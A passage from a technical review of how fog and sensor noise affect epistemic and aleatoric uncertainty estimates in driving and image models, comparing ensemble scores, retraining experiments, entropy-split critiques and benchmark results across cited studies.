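| Noise, *σ* = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% | 0.681 |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% | 0.864 |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.749 |

Heavy fog was almost indistinguishable from noise with *σ* = 30. It changed about the same share of explanations and paths, and the explanations were about equally useful as a warning. Light fog similarly matched noise with *σ* = 10, except that it added 0.06 m to the average error while the noise added only 0.01 m. These near-matches remove much of the problem of comparing corruptions of different strengths. When fog and noise cause equal instability, the measures do not show which one is present.

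Instability also differs from uncertainty. An explanation might change because the model is unfamiliar with foggy scenes or because the fog hides the car ahead, and the share of changed explanations doesn't distinguish these causes. Explanations can even change with little loss of accuracy. Dimming the images to 40% of their original brightness changed 39.0% of explanations, more than heavy fog did, but added only 0.05 m to the average error.

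The large path changes also need careful interpretation, because the deviation is the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 points of the path. A deviation of 5 m therefore corresponds to a typical displacement of about 0.6 m at each point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe deviations above 5 m as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed, but this is true only of much larger deviations. They also corrupted each frame separately and did not let the model's errors affect its later inputs, so the test provides little evidence about how often a car would crash.

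A change in the explanation was still a meaningful warning across the eight corruptions. The mean deviation was 21.8 m when the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same. However, a car driving in fog has no clean version of the scene to compare with, and the wording of a single explanation doesn't reveal the problem. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model described the lane ahead as clear with essentially the same certainty whether the images were clean or corrupted.

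## Is fog always epistemic and noise always aleatoric?

No, the balance between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends heavily, for both corruptions, on whether the model has trained on them. Researchers also disagree about the labels. Some use fog, rain and sensor noise together to test aleatoric uncertainty, while others use fog to test whether a model recognises unfamiliar conditions. A rise in the epistemic score in fog would count as a success in the second kind of test but might count as a fault in the first.

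### Why researchers label fog differently

Franchi, Belkhir and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Superpixel-Mix*, used both fog and noise to test aleatoric uncertainty. Their method trains a segmentation network on composites of two images, cut along the edges of patches of similar pixels. They trained networks on clear Cityscapes images, then tested them on images with added rain, with added fog, and with a mixture of corruptions that included Gaussian noise.

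Their reason is that aleatoric uncertainty comes from the way a camera acquires its data. The model should receive an image *x* but receives *x* + *n*, where *n* is noise. They used "epistemic" only for gaps in the model's knowledge, which they tested with unknown objects and roads resurfaced in water, sand or grass.

The formula *x* + *n* suits sensor noise better than fog. Fog changes the image in a regular way, which a model can partly learn to undo. The paper's results suggest this: fog lowered the ordinary network's mIoU by 6.6 points (from 76.5% to 69.9%) but the Superpixel-Mix network's by only 4.6 points (from 79.0% to 74.4%), although neither had trained on fog. If a better training method reduces the damage, at least the part it removes was epistemic under the definitions used here.

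*Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation* (Hariat, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) ran the same "aleatoric" tests with fog, rain and noise. The two papers share three authors, two of whom also worked on the MUAD driving dataset, so the agreement between these papers is weak evidence of a wider convention. Both papers measured accuracy, calibration and the probability the network gave to the correct labels, none of which separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

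*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), by contrast, treats recognizing fog and rain as part of an epistemic framework, because the aim is for a vehicle to cope with conditions it has not encountered before. OCCUQ makes a similar assumption when it uses fog to test an epistemic score.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* gives this view some experimental support. In its simulated driving scenarios, perception models disagreed most when there was dense fog and a low sun. But they also disagreed strongly in one scenario with no fog, rain or cloud, where an object was partly hidden. Disagreement in fog could therefore come from hidden detail as well as unfamiliarity.

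Sources disagree even on how to classify the effects of sunlight. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists sun glare and raindrops as aleatoric because they leave the model without features that distinguish the classes. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) lists over-exposure from sunlight and objects hidden behind other objects as epistemic, because the scene has only one true state, which more observation could reveal. That thesis keeps "aleatoric" for events that could still turn out in several ways. By the same rule, sensor noise would also be epistemic, because a dark shape at the roadside in a noisy image is already either a pedestrian or a post.

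*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) counts weather as aleatoric for a different reason, which is that nobody can predict exactly what conditions a car will meet. This is uncertainty about whether a journey will be foggy. It is compatible with the view that a car already in fog has epistemic uncertainty about what its camera shows.

Sensor noise is less controversial. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the standard view that it causes aleatoric uncertainty, which training cannot eliminate. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) similarly expects high aleatoric uncertainty from ordinary cameras at night. Both views are reasonable for a model that has learned what noisy or dark images look like. A model trained only in daylight would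 also have epistemic uncertainty at night.

### How MUAD labels weather

In MUAD, Franchi and colleagues class unseen weather as aleatoric, but they give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, they hypothesize that aleatoric uncertainty arises when the weather differs from the training set, and epistemic uncertainty when an object's class or appearance does. This is difficult to apply to fog, which changes the appearance of every object in the scene.

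The supplement divides aleatoric uncertainty further and places weather of this sort under "domain-shift uncertainty", which arises because the training set lacks variety. The supplement states that more training data can reduce this uncertainty, so it is epistemic under the definitions used here. MUAD and the papers that call fog epistemic may therefore predict much the same effects in fog and differ mainly in terminology.

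The MUAD training set contains only normal weather, while the test sets add fog, rain and snow at two intensities. In severe weather, the mIoU of one standard network fell from 68.9% to 22.5%, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.457. Some test sets also contain objects from classes absent from the training data, such as bears and bicycles. Detecting these objects from the network's confidence gave an AUROC of 0.862 in normal weather, but only 0.602 in severe weather.

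So the weather that MUAD calls aleatoric also spoiled its test of epistemic uncertainty. Confidence probably fell on ordinary cars and buildings too, so low confidence no longer distinguished the bear from them. The figures combine fog with rain and snow, and none of the networks was trained on bad weather, so the figures can't show how much of the uncertainty such training would have removed.

### What the label depends on

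Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the setting of the learning problem. They define a setting by the possible inputs, the possible answers, the types of model available, and the probability distribution that produces inputs and answers. They cite an earlier argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

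For a car in fog, a change to any of the four can move the line between the two kinds:

- **Inputs.** A thermal camera may show a pedestrian who is invisible in the ordinary image.
- **Answers.** If the car needs to know only that there is a vehicle ahead, it doesn't matter that fog has hidden the difference between a van and a lorry.
- **Models.** A network that combines many pixels can recover an object from noise that would defeat a network using one pixel, as in the dark-and-bright example.
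- **Distribution.** A large grey patch is more ambiguous on a motorway full of vans and lorries than on a street where lorries are banned.

True aleatoric uncertainty does not depend on the training data, so adding foggy training images does not change it, even if the aleatoric *score* rises.

This account normally assumes that the training and test images come from the same distribution, which isn't true when a model is trained in clear weather and tested in fog. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that after a sudden change of this kind, even assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult and perhaps impossible. They compare it to tossing a coin repeatedly to estimate its bias and how certain that estimate is, when neither figure is useful if someone then swaps the coin. An epistemic score learned in clear weather has a similar weakness in fog.

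Retraining is a practical way to test whether errors are epistemic or aleatoric. An experimenter can add corrupted images to the training set while keeping the inputs, the answers and the type of model the same. Any errors that disappear after retraining were epistemic. The errors that remain give only an upper limit on the aleatoric part, since more images or better training might remove some of them too.

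### What retraining changes in fog

Levy Birkental and colleagues ran such an experiment with their drone detector. They trained a second detector on an even mixture of clear and foggy images, with the same architecture, starting weights and training settings as the first. The table gives accuracy as mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds drones and how accurately it places its boxes. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The last column divides the improvement from fog training by the drop in the clear-trained detector's accuracy from its level in clear air.

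| Fog coefficient *β* | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.567 | 0.515 | n/a |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 63% |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 | 73% |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 | 67% |
| 0.12 | 0.038 | 0.243 | 39% |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 13% |

Training recovered roughly two-thirds of the loss in light and moderate fog, so most of that loss was epistemic. In the thickest fog, training recovered only about an eighth of the loss.

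The fog formula suggests why. At the centre of a full-size video frame, where most of the drones were, it leaves 11% of the contrast when *β* is 0.05, 2% when *β* is 0.09 and 0.2% when *β* is 0.14. At 0.2%, a black drone and a white sky differ by about half of one brightness level. The program then rounds the result to 256 levels, which removes nearly all the information that could show the drone, and no amount of foggy training data would restore it.

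Confidence followed a similar pattern. Once *β* reached about 0.09, the clear-trained detector made no correct detections with high confidence. Among the fog-trained detector's correct detections, the most common confidence stayed near 0.8 at every fog level. Both detectors received the same test images, so the images contained the evidence for those confident detections, and the clear-trained detector lost confidence because it had not learned to use it.

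The peak near 0.8 includes only the drones that the detector found. This synthetic fog is thinner away from the centre of the frame, and many of the drones it still found in the thickest fog were probably in those thinner areas. The peak therefore doesn't show that the detector was confident in thick fog in general.

Fog training lowered accuracy in clear air from 0.567 to 0.515, a drop of 9.1%. Levy Birkental and colleagues attribute this to extra false alarms, although the share of drones that the detector found fell almost as much (by 0.023) as the share of its detections that were correct (by 0.025). Whether fog training is worthwhile depends on how often the detector has to work in fog.

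The test fog came from the same program as the training fog, so the gains in real fog could be smaller. The fog-trained detector still performed better when the team made the fog darker or brighter than in training, but they tested this with only one training run of each detector. The study gives good evidence about what kind of uncertainty the fog caused, but it reported no epistemic or aleatoric score, so it doesn't show whether an estimator would have labelled that uncertainty correctly.

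### Familiar and unfamiliar noise

For noise, the best evidence comes from Ancell and colleagues, whose Bayesian network estimates the strength of a spot of light. In one experiment, they trained it on 15,000 images with background noise at levels chosen evenly between 1 and 2,048, then tested it at nine fixed levels across the same range. As the noise increased, the aleatoric score generally rose and the epistemic score stayed roughly constant.

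Researchers usually expect this response to noise. It occurred because the network was trained on every noise level and had learned how large its errors tended to be at each one.

One result that doesn't fit is the unusually high aleatoric score at level 1, where there was almost no noise. Ancell and colleagues suggest that these images are so alike that if one gets a high score, many others will too. Another possibility is that the network was trained on few images this clean, since 15,000 images spread over 2,048 levels is about seven per level.

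The team also tested a network on salt-and-pepper noise (another name for impulse noise), which was absent from its training set. This time the epistemic score rose as the noise got stronger. The researchers flagged an image as unfamiliar if its score was higher than those of 95% of ordinary images. When they enlarged the training set from 100 to 60,000 ordinary images, they flagged more of the noisy images.

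The comparison between the two experiments isn't perfectly controlled. Salt-and-pepper noise is new to the network, but it also differs in form from the background noise, and the researchers reported only its epistemic score. A cleaner test would train one network with a given type of noise and another without it, then compare their epistemic and aleatoric scores on that noise.

### A robot that responds differently to each score

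Engineers can also use familiarity with noise to stop an epistemic score from reacting to it. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube. The arm works from 36 numbers, such as its joint positions and the cube's location, not camera images. The same training approach could in principle apply to vision.

Five small networks predict how the readings will change after each movement. They trained on clean, moderately noisy and very noisy readings, but the correct answer was always the clean change, so they had to learn how the arm and cube behave despite the noise. The epistemic score is the gap between their average prediction and the change the sensors then measure. If the cube is heavier than it was in training, the arm moves differently from the prediction and the score should rise.

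The aleatoric score is the Mahalanobis distance between the current readings and normal ones. Each score has its own alarm and its own response:

- **High aleatoric score.** The system takes five fresh readings of the same moment and averages them, which cuts the variance of the noise to a fifth.
- **High epistemic score.** The system reduces the size of the arm's movement commands by 30%.

The table compares this with an arm that never responds and with one that applies both responses whenever either alarm goes off. The alarm columns give the share of time steps with an alarm, and the other columns give the share of 1,000 attempts that succeeded.

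| Condition | Aleatoric alarm | Epistemic alarm | Success, no response | Success, both responses together | Success, separate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8% | under 1% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Sensor noise | 85.2% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 80.6% | 94.2% |
| Cube twice as heavy | 6.1% | 12.4% | 72.4% | 70.1% | 84.2% |
| Noise and heavy cube | 84.6% | 13.8% | 44.6% | 59.4% | 80.4% |

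The alarms separated the two problems well, and the separate responses beat the combined one in every condition. Responding in the wrong way could be worse than not responding at all. With noisy sensors, weakening every movement lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 58.4%, and with the heavy cube, averaging the readings at every step lowered it from 72.4% to 64.8%.

It is less clear how much of the separation came from the noisy training data, because Kumar and colleagues didn't test an ensemble trained only on clean readings. Their system also cleaned up the readings on most of the noisy steps, which may have helped keep the epistemic alarm from going off. The clean-up relied on the simulator, which can freeze a moment and measure it five times. For a real robot, which can't do that, the team suggests a filter or a learned denoiser.

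The aleatoric label is also questionable here, as it was for the Mahalanobis score on pedestrian videos, because an accurate reading from an unusual position could presumably trigger the same response. This system's score responded to noise because the team had defined "normal" using only clean readings, so noisy ones fell outside that definition. The five networks had trained on noise and hardly responded to it.

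### A test with four cells

The usual expectation, that fog raises epistemic uncertainty and noise raises aleatoric uncertainty, fits a comparison between fog the model has never seen and noise it has learned about. If the epistemic and aleatoric scores respond differently in that comparison, the cause could be the type of corruption or whether the model was trained on it. A better test varies these two factors separately, using four conditions in which fog and noise are each either present in or absent from the training data.

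Three ensembles are enough to fill the cells. Engineers would train one on clear images only, one on clear and foggy images, and one on clear and noisy images, using the same architecture and total number of images for each. They would then test all three on clear, foggy and noisy copies of a separate set of photographs. The clear-only ensemble fills both "absent" cells. The noise-trained ensemble would be a riskier choice for testing unfamiliar fog, because training on noise can make a network more robust to other corruptions.

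The table gives the predictions for an estimator that works properly, compared with its scores on clear images.

| | Absent from training | Present in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Fog** | The epistemic score rises. The aleatoric score is unreliable, and confidence may stay too high. | The epistemic score stays near its clear-image level. The aleatoric score rises where fog hides detail, mostly on distant objects. Confidence roughly matches accuracy. |
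| **Noise** | The epistemic score rises. The aleatoric score is unreliable, and confidence may stay too high. | The epistemic score stays near its clear-image level. The aleatoric score rises with the strength of the noise, mostly on small or faint objects. Confidence roughly matches accuracy. |

If fog always caused epistemic uncertainty and noise always caused aleatoric uncertainty, the results would differ by corruption type (the rows), and training (the columns) would make little difference. Evidence from the drone detector and the Bayesian network suggests that training will make the larger difference.

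Not every estimator will produce these results. If an ensemble's members all make the same mistake in unfamiliar fog, its epistemic score will be low in a cell where it should be high. Retraining provides an independent check that can expose this failure. Suppose the clear-only ensemble is wrong on 40% of the foggy images and the fog-trained one on 15%. Then at least 25 percentage points of the original error were epistemic, regardless of the score.

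A corruption counts as "present in training" only if the training images include it at a similar strength. Noise with *σ* = 0.3 may still be unfamiliar to a network trained on noise with *σ* = 0.05, so the training images should cover the whole range used in the test, as they did in the experiment with the spot of light. Engineers also need to split the results for fog by distance, since training can help the network recognize nearby cars but not the most distant ones.

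The number of corrupted training images matters too. Engineers could train the fog ensemble several times, doubling the number of foggy images each time, and plot its error in fog. If the curve levels off, the remaining error is a reasonable estimate of the aleatoric part for that camera and type of network. If the error is still falling when the images run out, some of the remaining error is epistemic.

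## Why do the two scores tend to rise together?

In most of the experiments that reported both scores, fog and noise raised both. There are three possible reasons. The corruption may actually increase both kinds of uncertainty. The formulas may link the scores, because they calculate both from the same predicted probabilities. Or the model may make systematic errors that the aleatoric score counts as noise in the data. In the first case both scores should rise, so a joint rise doesn't prove that an estimator has failed.

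### How closely the scores are linked

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tests nineteen uncertainty methods. For the twelve that give a spread of possible predictions for each image, it applies the entropy split and measures the rank correlation between the two scores across the test images. A rank correlation of 1 means both scores put the images in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and were at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10.

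Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous training images, so a model also has less experience with them. To estimate how much this matters, Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet-ReaL, which has labels from several people for each image. The entropy of an image's labels measures aleatoric uncertainty without relying on the model. It is 0 if everyone chooses "terrier" and 1 bit if half choose "terrier" and half "spaniel". The rank correlation between this entropy and the models' epistemic scores was at most 0.45, well below 0.78.

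The gap between 0.45 and 0.78 is the benchmark's main evidence that the formulas themselves add to the correlation between the two scores, but the true gap may be smaller. Label entropy from a few annotators is only a rough measure of ambiguity, and random errors in a measure lower its correlation with other variables. The correlation between label entropy and real ambiguity is unknown, but if it were 0.6, the standard correction for such errors would raise 0.45 to 0.75.

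Human labels can also serve as a reference for corrupted images, but only if the corruption is mild, because the annotators saw the clean photograph. Light noise leaves a cat about as recognisable as before, so the labels still describe the image fairly well. Under heavy noise, people might be unable to tell the cat from a dog, yet the label entropy would still be 0 because nobody labelled the noisy copy. An aleatoric score that correctly rose would then look wrong. At high severity, researchers would have to collect new labels for the corrupted images.

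### When both uncertainties are really there

If the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties are correlated, accurate scores for them must be correlated too. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* and conclude that a high correlation alone can't show that disentanglement has failed.

For example, when the dark-and-bright classifier was tested in fog, the error that retraining removed and the error that remained both grew between 10 m and 25 m, so a perfect pair of scores would rise together over that range. Beyond 25 m the scores should separate, because retraining removed less and less of the error.

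The same argument applies to street scenes with both near and distant cars. In fog, distant cars lose more detail than near ones and also look less like the cars in clear training images. We can learn little about the estimator from a correlation across a whole scene unless we know how strongly the true uncertainties are correlated in that scene.

### Two scores from one set of probabilities

The formulas can also make the two scores correlate when the members' disagreement hasn't changed. Suppose an ensemble has two members that choose between "pedestrian" and "post". One member's log-odds (the difference between its two logits) are always 1 above a common centre, and the other's are always 1 below it. Only that centre changes in the table.

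| Centre of the log-odds | Members' probabilities for "pedestrian" | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.17 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 2 | 0.73 and 0.95 | 0.56 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 0 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |

The members' logits differ by the same amount in every row, but the epistemic score rises about twelvefold. This happens because the softmax function turns the same logit difference into a small probability difference near 0 or 1 and a larger one near 0.5. Any corruption that weakens the evidence for the top class and moves the predictions towards 0.5 can therefore raise both scores.

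Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando found a stable link between the two scores in *Position*, the 2026 paper with the cat-and-dog label test. They trained ensembles of five simple networks on CIFAR-10 and plotted the average epistemic score against the aleatoric score. The curve rose steeply at first and then flattened.

They then added CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise to the test set and sorted all the images by predicted uncertainty. Clean and noisy images at the same point in the order had very similar epistemic scores, and the curve hardly changed with the severity of the noise or the share of noisy images. Noise apparently moved images along the existing curve instead of giving them an unusually high epistemic score for their level of ambiguity. This is compatible with the earlier finding that noise raises the average epistemic score, because both scores rise along the curve. The noise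 was mild, though (*σ* of at most 0.10), and the networks were only about 68% accurate on clean images.

In the label test, swapping labels raised the average aleatoric score but hardly changed the average epistemic score, so the two looked well separated on average. Surprisingly, the curve linking the two scores across images also stayed almost the same. Images with a high aleatoric score still tended to have a high epistemic score, however many labels were wrong.

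The paper concludes that the link is intrinsic to how the model represents uncertainty. That may be too strong, because the swaps affected only two of the ten classes and most of the images used to produce the curve were of other things. The flat part of the curve may also explain why the average epistemic score stayed level, because cats and dogs that were already ambiguous could become much more so with little change in their epistemic score. Still, the test shows that the averages can look well separated even when the scores for individual images, which a car has to act on, are not.

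### The objection to the entropy split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the entropy split but dispute its interpretation. In one of their cases, a model has no information about an image with two possible labels, so every probability of "pedestrian" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The average prediction is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Averaging the entropy over all those probabilities gives 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits of mutual information.

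The formula therefore classes nearly three-quarters of this model's uncertainty as aleatoric, although the model has no information about how ambiguous the image is. The true aleatoric uncertainty could be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit. A second model might have established that the image is unambiguous, so that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, but have no information about which. Its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, even though it has ruled out more possibilities than the first model. Wimmer and colleagues argue that an epistemic measure should be highest under complete ignorance, and mutual information does not meet this requirement.

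A defender of mutual information could reply that it measures only how much the model would learn from one correct label about which prediction is right. One label would identify the right prediction for the second model, but for the first it would only make some probabilities a little more plausible than others. On this view, the number is correct, but "epistemic uncertainty" is a misleading name for it.

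If the members of an ensemble respond to a car in unfamiliar fog with probabilities scattered between 0 and 1, their average entropy, which is the aleatoric score, will be high even if the fog has hidden nothing important. Wimmer and colleagues make the general point that this score averages over the model's candidate predictions, so it can be trusted only if those candidates are close to the truth. The aleatoric score is therefore suspect whenever epistemic uncertainty is high.

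### The ceiling on mutual information

The two scores add up to the total entropy, which can't exceed log₂ *K* bits for *K* classes. This puts a ceiling on the epistemic score:

mutual information ≤ log₂ *K* − expected entropy

With two classes, if noise has pushed the expected entropy to 0.9 bits, the mutual information can be at most 0.1 bits, however unfamiliar the image is. For example, an ensemble trained on noisy night images might receive a night image of a kind of animal that was not in its training data. If all its members assign each class a probability near 0.5 because of the noise, the epistemic score will be near zero.

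De Jong and colleagues show the effect with two classes of points that are well separated on the left of a graph and overlap increasingly towards the right. A network with Monte Carlo dropout should be epistemically uncertain beyond the data on both sides, but its epistemic score rose only on the left, where the aleatoric score was low, and not on the right, where the aleatoric score was high.

The ceiling forces the epistemic score down when the aleatoric score is near its maximum, so it doesn't explain why the two scores rise together. But it can make a severity curve hard to interpret. As a corruption gets stronger, both scores may rise at first, and then the epistemic score may fall because the aleatoric score is nearing the ceiling, not because the images have become more familiar.

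An ensemble of *M* members also has an epistemic score of at most log₂ *M* bits, which Aldomà and colleagues treat as a basic weakness of ensembles. For five members the limit is 2.32 bits, while the maximum total entropy for ten classes is 3.32 bits. The ensemble reaches its limit only if each member is certain of a different class. This should be rare for a corrupted photograph of a familiar object, so the limit probably matters less in fog and noise tests than the one set by the number of classes.

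### Changing one source at a time

De Jong and colleagues change one true uncertainty and try to hold the other constant, which avoids relying on correlations across images. In one test, they train models on between 1% and 100% of the data. Less data should raise only the epistemic score. In the other, they shuffle between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should raise only the aleatoric score. They call a score consistent if it changes with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure, and orthogonal if it does not change with the other kind.

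The true uncertainties are unknown, so the team uses the model's error rate as a stand-in for whichever uncertainty the test changes. The table gives the correlation between each score and the error rate on CIFAR-10, using the entropy split. One ensemble has ten small networks trained from scratch, and the other has three ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Change | Score | Ideal | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
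|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less training data | Epistemic | 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Less training data | Aleatoric | 0 | −0.90 | above 0.9 |
| More shuffled labels | Aleatoric | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| More shuffled labels | Epistemic | 0 | 0.31 | above 0.9 |

The team combines the four results into an Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, the average distance of the results from their ideal values (using absolute values for the two correlations that should be zero). The error was 0.33 for the ensemble trained from scratch and 0.55 for the pretrained one. Both ensembles were fairly consistent, but neither was orthogonal.

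With less data, the ensemble trained from scratch failed in an unexpected direction, with its aleatoric score falling while its epistemic score rose. This was probably because its members became overconfident when the team repeated small training sets more often to keep the amount of training constant. In a toy experiment without the extra repetition, the models learned too simple a boundary between the classes, and the aleatoric score rose when data were scarce. The length of training can therefore determine whether the two scores move in the same direction.

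In the pretrained ensemble, both scores rose in both tests. Its three members started from the same pretrained weights, which probably limited how much their predictions differed, and its epistemic scores were very low throughout. Its different architecture and fewer members may also have contributed.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found a similar contrast with Bayesian networks. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and divided the percentage change in mutual information by the percentage change in the aleatoric score. A ratio of 0 is ideal, and a ratio of 1 means both scores changed by the same percentage. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was at most 0.04 in absolute value when they trained the whole network, but between 0.74 and 1.83 when they froze a pretrained network and trained only a new Bayesian part on top.

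Toure and Stephens suggest that the high correlations in the 2024 benchmark partly reflect its use of pretrained networks. This can't be the full explanation, because the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks, which de Jong and colleagues describe as trained from scratch, had even higher correlations than its ImageNet ones. The ratio also compares averages from differently trained models, while the benchmark compares images within one test set. The cat-and-dog test showed that averages can separate even when the scores for individual images don't.

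On ImageNet, de Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks from scratch. Its epistemic score passed both tests because it closely followed the amount of data and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the error caused by shuffled labels. The aleatoric score failed because it had an absolute correlation of 0.947 with the error caused by missing data. These results are more favorable to mutual information than the benchmark's, but they come from a single run with four levels of label noise. A score that rises and then falls can also have a correlation near zero, and the ceiling would produce that pattern.

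The version of the split based on logit variances did much worse. With an ensemble on CIFAR-10, the correlation between its epistemic score and the error from shuffled labels was 0.996. This score can be high even when the ensemble members agree, because it also rises when the average logits are nearly equal, as happens with shuffled labels.

De Jong and colleagues deliberately leave image corruptions out of their measure. Some ordinary training photographs are blurred or heavily compressed, and a model may have learned that such images are often ambiguous. A corruption can then change both the true epistemic and the true aleatoric uncertainty. The researchers also reject annotator disagreement as a ground truth, because people may disagree about a feature that is present but hard to find. This is another reason to treat the benchmark's figure of 0.45 as a rough estimate.

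### Systematic error that looks like noise

A joint rise can also start with the model's mistakes. Suppose every member of an ensemble underestimates the distance to cars in moderate fog by 3 m, and the random error in the measured distances has a variance of 1. Training with the loss leads each member to predict its typical squared error, which is 3² + 1 = 10, so the aleatoric score is ten times too high. The epistemic score, which is the variance of the members' estimates, stays near zero because they all make the same mistake.

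Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman develop this argument in a different *Position* paper, also from 2026, about the incompleteness of epistemic estimates. Their example is a curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. An ensemble smoothed over the wiggles, so on the left its aleatoric score was too high and its epistemic score was low, the opposite of the truth. The cause was regularisation, which keeps a network's answers simple so that it doesn't memorise its training data.

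In less extreme cases, the ensemble members share some of the error and differ in the rest. The shared part raises the aleatoric score and the rest raises the epistemic score, so a purely epistemic problem raises both scores. The calculation applies only to conditions the network trained on, such as when it saw fog in training but was too simple to handle it.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that ensemble disagreement captures only part of the error that differs between models. The members usually train on the same data, so their disagreement doesn't reflect how the answers would vary with different data. The team drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. The predictions of these 200 networks varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble, even when each ensemble member was given a resampled version of the data. The team recommends treating an epistemic score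 as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and testing for bias separately.

Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried to separate the scores by training different networks in sequence. One network learns the best estimate. A second learns the size of the first's squared errors, which becomes the aleatoric score. Finally, a Bayesian network learns the estimate again with this noise level fixed, and the spread of its predictions is the epistemic score. On photographs of faces with several age labels each, the method estimated the spread of the labels better than a Bayesian network that learned the estimate and the noise level together.

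Yi and Bessa's separate variance network didn't solve the problem under covariate shift. On shifted images in regression tasks, where the answer is a number, both scores rose, although they expected only the epistemic score to rise. They attribute part of the rise to unwanted inflation of the aleatoric score. The variance network learned only from familiar images, so nothing kept its output stable on unfamiliar ones. It is also trained on the first network's errors, on the assumption that these are mostly noise, so any systematic error inflates the aleatoric score.

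### Scores compared with known uncertainties

All these tests lack the true values of the two uncertainties. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided this problem by generating the answers themselves. They kept the inputs of 13 real data tables, such as measurements of wine, drew a random function to turn each input into a number, and added noise of known strength. Because they knew how the functions were drawn, they could calculate which ones remained plausible given a model's training data.

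The true aleatoric uncertainty here is the variance of the added noise. Epistemic uncertainty has two main definitions here. The first is the variance of the plausible functions' values at a given input. The second adds the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average of those values, so that it includes systematic error. The tests covered 17 methods on 312 tasks.

The aleatoric scores had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.86 with the true values, and the epistemic scores had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.69 when the true values included the model's own error. SNGP-Het and VLGP, which both use Gaussian processes, did best on both scores. SNGP-Het puts its Gaussian process on top of a network with spectral normalisation. For every method, the epistemic score matched the variance of the plausible functions better than it matched the definition that included the model's error,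 which supports the argument that these scores miss bias.

The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties were themselves correlated, with an average correlation of 0.42 under the definition based on the variance of the plausible functions. The table shows how much higher the correlation between the estimated scores was under each definition.

| Method | Correlation between its two scores | Excess, variance only | Excess, model's error included |
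|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| NGBoost-NIG (decision trees) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

By the narrower definition, the ensemble's scores were slightly less correlated than they should have been. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the excess correlation is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. The table also shows that a low correlation doesn't make a method accurate, since the ensemble had a lower correlation than SNGP-Het and VLGP but tracked the true uncertainties less closely.

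The framework covers only regression on tabular data. Regression has no softmax and no fixed maximum uncertainty, so the framework leaves out two of the mechanisms that distort scores in image classification. The results show that good separation is possible in principle, but an ensemble that does well on these regression tasks could still do badly on foggy photographs.

### Taking the scores from different parts of the model

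If shared outputs cause some of the link, one remedy is to calculate the two scores from different sources. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using a Mahalanobis distance in feature space as the epistemic score and calculating the aleatoric score from an ordinary network's predictions. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between these two scores was only 0.15. The distance was also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed, as an epistemic score should be if their disagreement reflects only ambiguity.

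The evidence that the distance measures epistemic uncertainty is weaker. The Mahalanobis method was the best at separating clean ImageNet images from corrupted ones at severity 2, but it was also the only method trained on corrupted images of that severity. Its advantage disappeared at severity 3. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which uses feature density in a similar way but without that training, was the worst in the severity 2 test, with an AUROC of 0.675.

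If the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties on ImageNet have a correlation near 0.45, accurate scores should too, and a correlation of 0.15 could be too low. Low correlation doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because two independent random scores would have a correlation of zero. Researchers still have to check each score against the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure.

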